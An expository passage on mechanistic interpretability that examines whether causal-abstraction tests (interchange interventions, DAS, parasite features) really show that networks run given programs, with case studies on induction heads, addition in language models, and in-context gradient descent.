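Circuit faithfulness is a different criterion. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections, and it is faithful to a behaviour if the network still shows that behaviour when researchers disable all the other connections. They may disable, or ablate, a connection by setting its value to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues represent such a test with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the other connections are disabled. The test shows that a faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but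 not what the circuit's parts compute.

The small network shows how limited this information can be. If we set the last two neurons of the second layer to 0, y becomes |d1 − d2|, and all 16 answers are still right. They also stay right if we set each of these neurons to its average, 0.5. These results suggest that the circuit without these neurons is faithful, but if we replace their values with those from an input on which both pairs differ, every answer that should be 0 becomes 1. These tests would give the same results whether we had the original program or the rival in mind.

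### Inputs outside the tested set

None of these criteria requires the match to continue for every possible input.

| Criterion | What must hold | What follows for untested inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstraction | Every intervention that the alignment map covers has the result the program gives | The match must hold for all inputs the map covers, tested or not, but need not hold for others |
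| IIA | The network gives the program's answer on a high share of sampled interchanges | The score is an estimate for inputs drawn in the same way |
| IIA after DAS | The same, with the best rotation the search found | The same, provided the score comes from inputs that played no part in the search |
| Causal scrubbing | Performance survives replacements that the program treats as equivalent | Nothing beyond the inputs that researchers sample from |
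| Circuit faithfulness | The behaviour survives without the other connections | Nothing beyond the inputs that define the behaviour |

Which program appears to match can depend on the test inputs. If A2 equals A3 on every tested input, then D1 always equals B1 and D2 always equals B2. The rival program would then have an IIA of 100%, although the network can't be running it on the full set of 16 inputs.

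A perfect match on one set of inputs may also fail to hold outside that set. The small network's alignment map covers only inputs of 0 and 1, but we can test the network on other numbers. On (3, 0, 1, 0) both pairs differ, and the network gives the correct answer, 1. On (200, 0, 1, 0) both pairs differ again, but y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network wrongly gives 0. In general, it fails when one difference is more than 199 times the other. The circuit without the last two neurons already fails on (3, 0, 1, 0).

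The alignment map also has to leave out internal states that no input produces. With inputs of 0 and 1, h1 and h2 are never both 1. If we set both to 1, the rule for B1 would give 1, because the two neurons are equal. But d1 would be 2, and if the second pair matched, the network would answer 0 where the program gives 1. Interchange interventions avoid this state because they copy only values that some input has produced.

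People usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. A child who runs the general program should also be able to compare a pair of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, the state that represented "same" for faces did so only within a limited domain. The same could be true of a trained network. The risk is greater with DAS, because an alignment map fitted to a narrow set of inputs can overfit them.

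## Can a network pass the causal test without running the program?

A network can get a perfect score on the causal test without running the program. The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), depends on the alignment map that connects the program's variables to the network's states, and a flexible enough map can make the two match even when the network works in some other way. Philosophers faced an early form of this problem in the 1980s, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

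Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program only switches back and forth between two states, A and B, and a rock lies in the sun for four minutes. The rock keeps warming up, so its exact state is never the same twice. If its states in the four minutes are r1, r2, r3 and r4, we can let A stand for "r1 or r3" and B for "r2 or r4". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. John Searle similarly thought the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matches the word processor WordStar. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (Zenil, 2013) calls this a strong criticism of the idea that natural objects compute, because the idea means little if no physical system could fail to compute.

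David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would happen in cases that never arise. If the rock had started in r3, nothing guarantees that it would have gone on to r2 or r4. Most programs also have several variables that interact, whereas Putnam's translation treats each state of the rock as a single unit. Chalmers therefore also held that a system runs a program only if it has a separate part for each variable and these parts affect one another as the variables do.

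Causal abstraction makes this idea precise, and interchange interventions create the cases that wouldn't otherwise arise. A rock would fail such a test. But someone still has to decide what the system's parts are. In a trained network, researchers have to search for them, and a search with enough freedom can repeat Putnam's trick of choosing a mapping that makes the system count as running the program.

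### What an unrestricted map can do

Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates a layer's coordinates before it swaps some of them. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any function that one can undo. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between a program and a network, under five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with finite strings of text.
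2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give every program variable a place.
5. The network solves the task, so its answers are the same as the program's.

The second assumption matters a great deal. In the small hand-built network that compares two pairs of bits, the rival program failed because two inputs with different values of its variable D1 produced the same hidden state. A program can seldom be ruled out this way in a transformer. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input a different hidden state, and trained networks seem to come close.

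Suppose a network keeps all 16 inputs distinct, and we want it to appear to run the rival program. We can build a map that contains a table of the 16 hidden states. The map looks up which input produced a state, computes D1 from that input, and puts D1 in one coordinate and the input's identity in another. We then copy D1 from a source into a base. If the two have the same D1, nothing changes, and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, no input produces the resulting combination of coordinates, so we can assign it to a hidden state that leads to the answer the rival program predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The network passes every interchange only because the map runs the program.

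The fifth assumption limits the theorem to programs that give the same outputs as the network. Even so, the theorem weakens arguments from a compiled transformer to a trained one. With unrestricted maps, every such program passes the causal test, so passing it with program P shows only that the trained network gives P's outputs, which was already assumed.

### Maps of increasing power

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. To find out what happens in practice, they trained maps of three strengths. The weakest picks out whole neurons. The next rotates the layer's coordinates, as DAS does. The strongest is a neural network whose steps can all be reversed.

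They began with the program for comparing two pairs of objects, where each object is a list of four numbers, and an MLP that did the task with more than 99% accuracy. With rotations, the program's IIA fell substantially in the third layer. One would normally conclude that the network no longer holds the two comparisons separately there. With the strongest map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the conclusion about where the network holds the comparisons separately depended on the choice of map. The strongest map also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

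Another program copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the strongest map was too small, since the network's states did seem to contain the first object's identity. A low score can therefore also result from a limited map, even when the network contains the information the program uses.

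The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The program's single variable records whether the person who gives the drink is named first or second, and the program outputs the other name. With the strongest map, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The program also matched the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less well after training than before.

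In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. With rotations, IIA instead rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. It was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn a little of the task by itself.

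These experiments go beyond the theorem, because a network that can't do the task violates the fifth assumption. They also give a rough idea of how often a network passes the test without running the program. In the earlier histogram example, a successful intervention raised someone's credence that the network ran the program from 0.22 to 0.84, because success was much more likely if it did. If a flexible map makes success equally likely whether or not the network runs the program, the credence stays at 0.22.

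### Many explanations with perfect scores

Restricting the map to whole neurons doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for the patterns 1, 0 and 0, 1, and accept either.

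The main example from Méloux and colleagues had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search. They first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate programs and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the programs' variables. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each program.

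The number 159 overstates the problem if the question is which program a network runs, because Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two different places as two explanations. That is reasonable if one wants to know where a network computes something, but a network could hold the same variable in several places. The more serious finding is that both programs passed. This may be partly because two bits have only four combinations, which leaves 16 pairs of base and source to tell the programs apart (ignoring the noise that the researchers sometimes added).

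As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for programs rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was correct, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that needing one more neuron is enough reason to dismiss an explanation.

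More demanding training helped somewhat. When a network had to learn several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. The researchers had expected this, because a network with more to learn has less spare capacity. A language model has to learn far more tasks, which might leave fewer possible explanations for each one, but it also has far more neurons.

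Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in pretrained language models. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted the study. The demonstration gave a model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, who killed Simba's father. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

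Yavuz used smaller models and questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character in The Lion King. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the model answers only the first step, here "Simba". This often made the model prefer the first step's answer to the final one, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

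| Model | Questions on which the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly favored the right answer, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. This is a small study by one person, and it concerns groups of neurons, not whole programs. Two subsets with the same effect might carry the same variable. Still, the study shows that changing a model's answer through one group of neurons doesn't establish that the group is the only place where the model does that step.

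Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a control using random neurons can mislead. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons had similar effects on new questions. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

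### The dispute over subspaces

A simple rotation can create a match from two unrelated directions. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a layer has an idle coordinate and a dormant one. The idle coordinate is 1 when some statement is true and −1 when it is false, but no later layer uses it. The dormant coordinate is 0 on every input, but if someone raised it, the network would answer "yes", and if someone lowered it, the network would answer "no". The network works out its normal answers elsewhere. Take a base where the statement is false and a source where it is true:

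| What we copy from the source | Base state (idle, dormant) before | After | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idle coordinate | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | Stays "no" |
| The dormant coordinate | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Stays "no" |
| The direction halfway between them | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | Changes to "yes" |

Copying either coordinate alone has no effect. Copying along the diagonal works because the source and the base differ along the idle coordinate, and the copy turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant coordinate. DAS searches for rotations that make interchanges succeed, so it could well select the diagonal and report a variable that the network never uses.

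Makelov and colleagues considered such explanations unfaithful because they depend on a direction that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a genuine variable can also lie partly along such directions. For example, a network might set both coordinates to 1 when the statement is true and to −1 when it is false, while later layers use only the second. The diagonal is then a natural description of where the network keeps the variable, even though the first coordinate has no effect. They also argued that explanations from DAS are still useful because they let people predict and control the network's behaviour. Atticus Geiger is a co-author on both sides.

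Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored direction doesn't prove that a match is spurious. In this example, though, copying the second coordinate alone distinguishes the two cases. It changes the answer in their kind of network, where the coordinate varies with the truth of the statement, but not in the illusion, where the coordinate is always 0. Their argument from usefulness is weaker here, because successful control shows what an experimenter can make the network do, while the claim that it runs a program is about how it reaches its answers when nobody interferes.

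### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a spurious match can combine two directions that are both active in ordinary use, without needing an idle or a dormant direction. One direction separates inputs by some feature, and the other influences the output. If the two are unrelated in the network's own computation, the paper calls the combination a parasite feature.

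Their main example is a program that uses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. It would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Running this program would not help a model predict English. But a model trained on English does distinguish men from women, which it needs to do for pronouns, and it has a direction that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural.

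To see how a map can join the two, write an interchange on a single coordinate as:

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) × w

Here r is the direction along which we compare the source with the base, and w is the direction in which we push the base. With a rotation, r and w are the same, so a rotation can do no better than a compromise like the diagonal. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the layer's coordinates, which allows r and w to differ, so it can measure gender while changing number.

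Suppose masculine subjects lie between −1.1 and −0.9 along the gender direction, and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. All the subjects are singular and lie between −5 and −3 along the number direction, where values below −1 give a singular verb and values above 1 give a plural one. Suppose also that the map pushes the state along the number direction by five times the difference in gender. Copying from a feminine source to a masculine base then pushes it by at least 5 × 1.8 = 9, which moves even a state at −5 to 4 and makes the verb plural. Copying between two masculine subjects pushes it by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the verb stays singular. It also stays singular when copying from a masculine source to a feminine base. All three results agree with the absurd program. Only copying between two feminine subjects fails, because the program gives a plural verb and the model still gives a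 singular one.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a linear map always exists if the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread within each class. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole layer and then apply a linear map to two of its coordinates. One of them let the researchers control verbs through gender in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Rotations alone had some effect but didn't work consistently.

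### Carrying the one

Nobody would seriously propose the program about gender, but the same thing happened with a program that people do use. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4 to get 11, writes down 1 and carries 1, then adds 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 91. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might have a variable for the carried 1. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, but searches using rotations had not found this variable in it.

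The slightly more flexible map appeared to find the carry variable at layer 20. When researchers copy this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, the program predicts that the answer will drop from 91 to 81. Llama's answers usually changed as predicted. By the standards of an ordinary causal test, this is strong evidence that Llama carries the one.

To examine the match more closely, Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved the model's state to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how its answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but they all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer went up or down by 10 only along the other diagonal. When they repeated the test for a genuine feature, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the singular and plural sentences each lay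 in the region where the model produces the matching verb form.

They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by some other number. For every number from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of interventions succeeded. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7 to the answer, so if a program with such a carry passes the test as easily as the correct one, passing is very weak evidence about how the model adds.

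Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random subspaces of the same size. The model evidently doesn't need this subspace to add, but this check alone doesn't rule out that the model uses it, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Together, the three checks make a strong case that the match was spurious. Llama might still have a carry variable in some other form, such as a nonlinear one.

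### How to make the test stricter

The most obvious remedy is to limit the map. The general theorem does not cover linear maps, and in the Pythia experiments, the scores for rotations followed what the model could do. But linear maps can still find parasites, and a network may store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols, using a vector's direction to represent the symbol and its length to represent the symbol's position. When they wrote in 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear form in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who test only linear maps would be unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues (2025) offer no general rule for choosing between a simple map and an accurate one, and recommend deciding case by case.

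Geiger and colleagues think prediction and generalization are the best guide to which matches to take seriously. On this view, an alignment should predict how the network behaves on inputs that weren't used to find it. This test exposes some bad maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained their strongest map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. But the same sort of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to be different in kind.

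Parasites can pass even this harder test. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues asked Llama for the overall sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." They trained a map to connect entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative sentiment, whatever the adjectives said. They tested it on nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training. Copying from a sentence about the other topic still made the target answer about 37 times more probable relative to its opposite. The model's directions for food and sentiment both extend to new words, so a combination of the two does too.

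Ablation tests whether the network needs the proposed variable, and removing the subspace in Llama gave evidence against the carry variable. But ablation can lead us to reject a real variable if the network holds a second copy or can compensate for the loss. It can also lead us to accept a false one, as with the neurons for capital cities, which seemed important when Yavuz set them to zero. Replacing a state with its value on comparable inputs is safer than setting it to zero, because it preserves whatever the network needs on every question.

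Another safeguard is to repeat the whole search on networks with random weights. If these score as high as the trained network, the map probably accounts for the score. With the strongest maps, the untrained Pythia models already scored 100%, so a trained model could not have scored higher. A low score on untrained networks is less informative. Parasites combine directions that a network may acquire only through training, such as the one for singular and plural verbs, so a trained network could pass without running the program even if an untrained one fails.

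Testing rival programs is perhaps the most revealing check, and it takes little extra work once the search is set up. If a map lets a program pass when its carry is worth 7, or when its verbs agree with gender, the method accepts too much. But someone has to think of the rivals, and when two sensible programs both pass, as they did in the XOR network, the test can't distinguish between them. A rival may also fail only because the map was too weak to match it, as seems to have happened with the program that copies the first object.

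Suppose a researcher fits a rotation to a trained letter-counting transformer and finds a direction that seems to hold the histogram program's 1/(1+n). They could fit the rotation on strings of a, b and c and test it on strings of d, e and f. They could also replace the value along this direction with its average, which should make the network miscount. Finally, they could try to fit a direction that makes each count depend on something irrelevant, such as the last letter of the string. If the original direction passed the first two tests and the attempt to fit an irrelevant one failed, the histogram program would have much better support than a high IIA alone could give it.

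Even then, interchange interventions couldn't show whether the network holds 1/(1+n) or n/(1+n). Each formula gives a different value for each count, so copying the value from a letter that occurs three times makes the answer 3 in either case. To tell the formulas apart, the researcher would have to look at the values themselves.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some non-uniqueness may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to serve a purpose, such as predicting or controlling a network's behaviour. If two explanations both do this, there may be no need to choose between them. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to predict a network's counts doesn't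 need to know whether the network holds 1/(1+n) or n/(1+n).

People who take the pragmatic view still have to state which predictions they care about, because an explanation can be useful for controlling a network but misleading about what happens when part of it fails. The supposed carry variable in Llama, for example, is useful for changing the model's output from 91 to 81. But someone who expected the model to stop carrying correctly without that subspace would be wrong.

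The view also doesn't justify inferring how trained networks work from compiled transformers. Anyone who concludes that a trained network runs the compiled program is choosing that program over others with the same outputs. If those other programs pass the same causal tests, the fact that someone compiled this one is no reason to prefer it.

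## Do large language models run the programs constructed for them?

Language models seem to run at least one simple program that people first worked out by hand, a program that copies from earlier text. It explains less of what they do than researchers once hoped. For addition, models apparently don't use the program most people would write. For learning a numerical rule from examples, researchers have found a constructed program in small networks trained only on that task, but nobody has shown that language models run it.

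### Copying from context

The copying program is the induction head, the pair of attention heads in different layers that small transformers also learned for copying strings. The pair looks up which token followed the current one earlier in the text and makes that token more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs", the pair raises the probability of "Dursley".

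Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a looser version of this program, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, could account for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token.

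"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Single-layer models, which can't run the two-step program, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

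Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could match on a mixture of the current token and the one before it. This removed the need for the first of the two heads, which only fetches the previous token. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

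The evidence for large models was weaker. The researchers didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only 15 snapshots of each one from training. They also pointed out that the two changes might have coincided for another reason. For example, a model might learn at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Since loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, a constant difference doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stays the same.

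### Which heads learn a task from examples?

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Italy:". A head that copies literally can find what followed earlier colons, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". This might make capitals more likely, but the head can't supply "Rome" if Rome hasn't appeared in the prompt.

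Two groups of researchers had found another mechanism that could help, in which some attention heads produce a "function vector" that represents the task. Adding this vector to a model's internal state can make the model do the task without useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

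To find the heads that produce function vectors, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. They identified induction heads by how strongly each head attends to the right place in a repeated sequence of random tokens.

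The two groups hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, usually around the 90th to 95th percentile.

Because of this correlation, removing induction heads can also remove heads that produce function vectors. Removing induction heads initially seemed to damage few-shot learning, but when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. These results are averages over 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

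They also repeated the experiment with the 2022 measure of in-context learning. By that measure, removing induction heads mattered more than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. The earlier researchers had therefore measured a real effect, but it was a poor guide to few-shot learning. In the smallest model, however, which had 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy.

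Induction heads may still help a model develop few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, around when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 steps, and many had earlier behaved like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that models first learn the simpler induction mechanism and then build the more complex function-vector mechanism from it. However, some function-vector heads never went through an induction stage.

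Pretrained models therefore do contain the induction program, as expected, but it was a mistake to expect that program to explain few-shot learning as well. Calling the important heads function-vector heads doesn't supply a program that explains it either. A function vector shows that information about the task passes through certain heads, but not how the model extracts that information from the examples or uses it to get from "Italy" to "Rome". Some of those heads might even be using a loose form of induction, which the test for induction heads would miss because it detects only literal repetition.

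### Adding two numbers

The schoolbook method for adding two-digit numbers, which carries a 1 from one column to the next, is easy to write as a program, and a compiler could turn that program into a transformer.

There is little reason for some language models to add numbers digit by digit. The Llama 3 models, for example, read 36 and 59 as one token each and produce both digits of the sum, 95, at once as a single token. A program that starts with columns of digits would first have to recover the digits from each number's vector.

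Three studies published in 2025 examined the mechanism that language models do use. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, traced arithmetic in several models, including Llama 3, to a small share of the MLP neurons. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. One might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer becomes the most likely because it fits the most rules. Switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a particular problem reduced accuracy more than switching off other neurons. In a Pythia model, these rules of thumb were the main source of correct answers from early in training.

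In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent a number as a vector close to a point on a helix, a curve that winds round as it moves forward. The forward movement represents the number's size. The winding consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so all numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with period 10. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helix positions to get the helix position of the sum, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

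Adding angles on the circles can give the sum without carrying. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same direction as 180, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 corrects such errors because neighbouring numbers on it are 36 degrees apart.

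The third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties, another computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. The traced computation looked quite different, so the model had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of addition.

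### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three accounts agree more than their titles suggest, and at the level of single neurons they could be describing similar mechanisms. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, and it may also be detecting a position on the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds to answers in the nineties could belong to the path that estimates size. McCracken and colleagues describe small networks trained on modular addition in much the same way: each neuron responds to a stretch of a circle, and the right answer is the one consistent with all of them.

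The two accounts may disagree about where the rules get their information. If a model first computes the helix position of the sum, later neurons can get the answer's last digit and size from it. If the model has only a collection of rules, each neuron might respond directly to patterns in the two numbers, and no state would represent the sum as a whole. Changing the supposed position of the sum could distinguish the two. For 36 + 59, turning the position's period-10 circle forward by 36 degrees, or one digit, should change the answer from 95 to 96 if later neurons use that position, and should have no effect if they respond directly to 36 and 59.

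Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that the helix matters by making such changes to internal states, but they say they don't know exactly how the model combines two helices into one. It's therefore unclear whether the model runs the Clock in the strict sense, which requires multiplying coordinates. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that even small networks trained on modular addition do this. The studies also used different models, which may not all add the same way.

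None of them found the schoolbook program, and the carry variable that seemed to appear in Llama-3.1-8B turned out to be a parasite feature. So language models probably don't run the schoolbook program on short sums they answer in one step, even though it can be compiled into a transformer. Longer sums could be different, because a model that writes out its working can carry digits in the text, whatever it does internally to produce each one.

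### Gradient descent as a program

The third behaviour is learning a numerical rule from examples. The prompt contains input-output pairs, such as 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by a new input. In the simplest version, the rule multiplies the input x by an unknown weight W. One way to find W is to start with a guess and use gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the examples.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can perform one such step. If the first guess is W = 0, the step size is η and there are N examples, one step gives:

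W = (η/N) × the sum of yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is therefore:

(η/N) × the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head can compute this sum directly. Its query is the new input x, its keys are the inputs xᵢ, and its values are the outputs yᵢ. The head has to use its scores without a softmax, which makes it a linear attention head.

With the two examples above, a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction is (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is right. If the second example is 3 → 6 instead, the same step size gives (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 6 × 9) = 12, twice the right answer. One step of a fixed size therefore only approximates the answer, and more layers can improve the approximation by taking further steps.

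Von Oswald and colleagues then trained networks to see whether they would find this construction. Each task used a new rule and gave ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers. A single trained linear attention layer reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and the two also behaved alike on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. After a correction for scale, the layer's weights closely matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well. These results about the weights are much stronger evidence that the layer had learned the construction than matching answers alone would be.

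Deeper networks outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, the researchers' original program, and their predictions moved away from it during training. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues called GD++, in which each step also transforms the inputs to correct for the examples varying more in some directions than in others. For networks with five different layers, GD++ needed ten extra adjustable numbers to fit, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved accuracy. As with the models that followed a shuffle, the first construction led researchers to the right family of programs, but they had to look at trained networks to identify the right program within it.

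These experiments put each input and its output into the same token, which ordinary text doesn't do. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to bring each pair together in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. The first layer needed a softmax to learn the pairing. With softmax attention and layer normalization throughout, as in a standard transformer, the network matched the construction less closely, and the researchers had to modify the architecture slightly.

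### Proofs that training finds the construction

Theorists later proved that the best prediction a single linear attention layer can make on this task is equivalent to one step of gradient descent. Any training method that minimizes the loss must therefore arrive at something equivalent, which partly explains why the single layer matched so well.

More recent proofs cover several steps of gradient descent. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a network that has to output the hidden weights. If it must answer immediately, it can do no better than one step, with a step size of n/(n + d + 1) for n examples with inputs of d numbers, or about 0.65 for 20 examples of ten numbers. If it can output intermediate estimates and read them back, the same layer can take one step per estimate. The number of steps needed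 for an accurate answer grows only with the logarithm of d.

They proved that training finds this solution under the following assumptions:

- The network is a single linear attention layer, with no softmax and no MLP.
- Most of its weights start at exactly zero, the two main blocks of weights start in a specially matched form, and one weight stays fixed.
- The examples follow a normal distribution, and training uses the average loss over all possible examples instead of a finite sample.
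- Training supervises every intermediate estimate with the result of a real gradient-descent step.

The last assumption matters most here, because the training data contain the steps of the program. The proof shows that a simple network can learn an algorithm from a complete demonstration. This isn't obvious, since small errors could have accumulated when the network used its own estimates as input. The proof also covers some kinds of input that were not in the training data. But it doesn't show that a network would learn gradient descent if it were trained only on the right answers, without the steps.

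Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, asked what happens if the demonstrations stop. They first train a similar network on gradient-descent steps, then train it further by comparing each of its estimates with the true weights. The network moves away from gradient descent towards the Heavy-Ball method, which adds momentum by repeating part of the previous change:

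wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α × gradient + β × (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

The network follows the program researchers taught it only temporarily. Under the assumptions of the proof, its later estimates come close to those of the best Heavy-Ball method, one step behind, although nobody showed it that method. Heavy-Ball gets close to the answer in fewer steps than the taught program.

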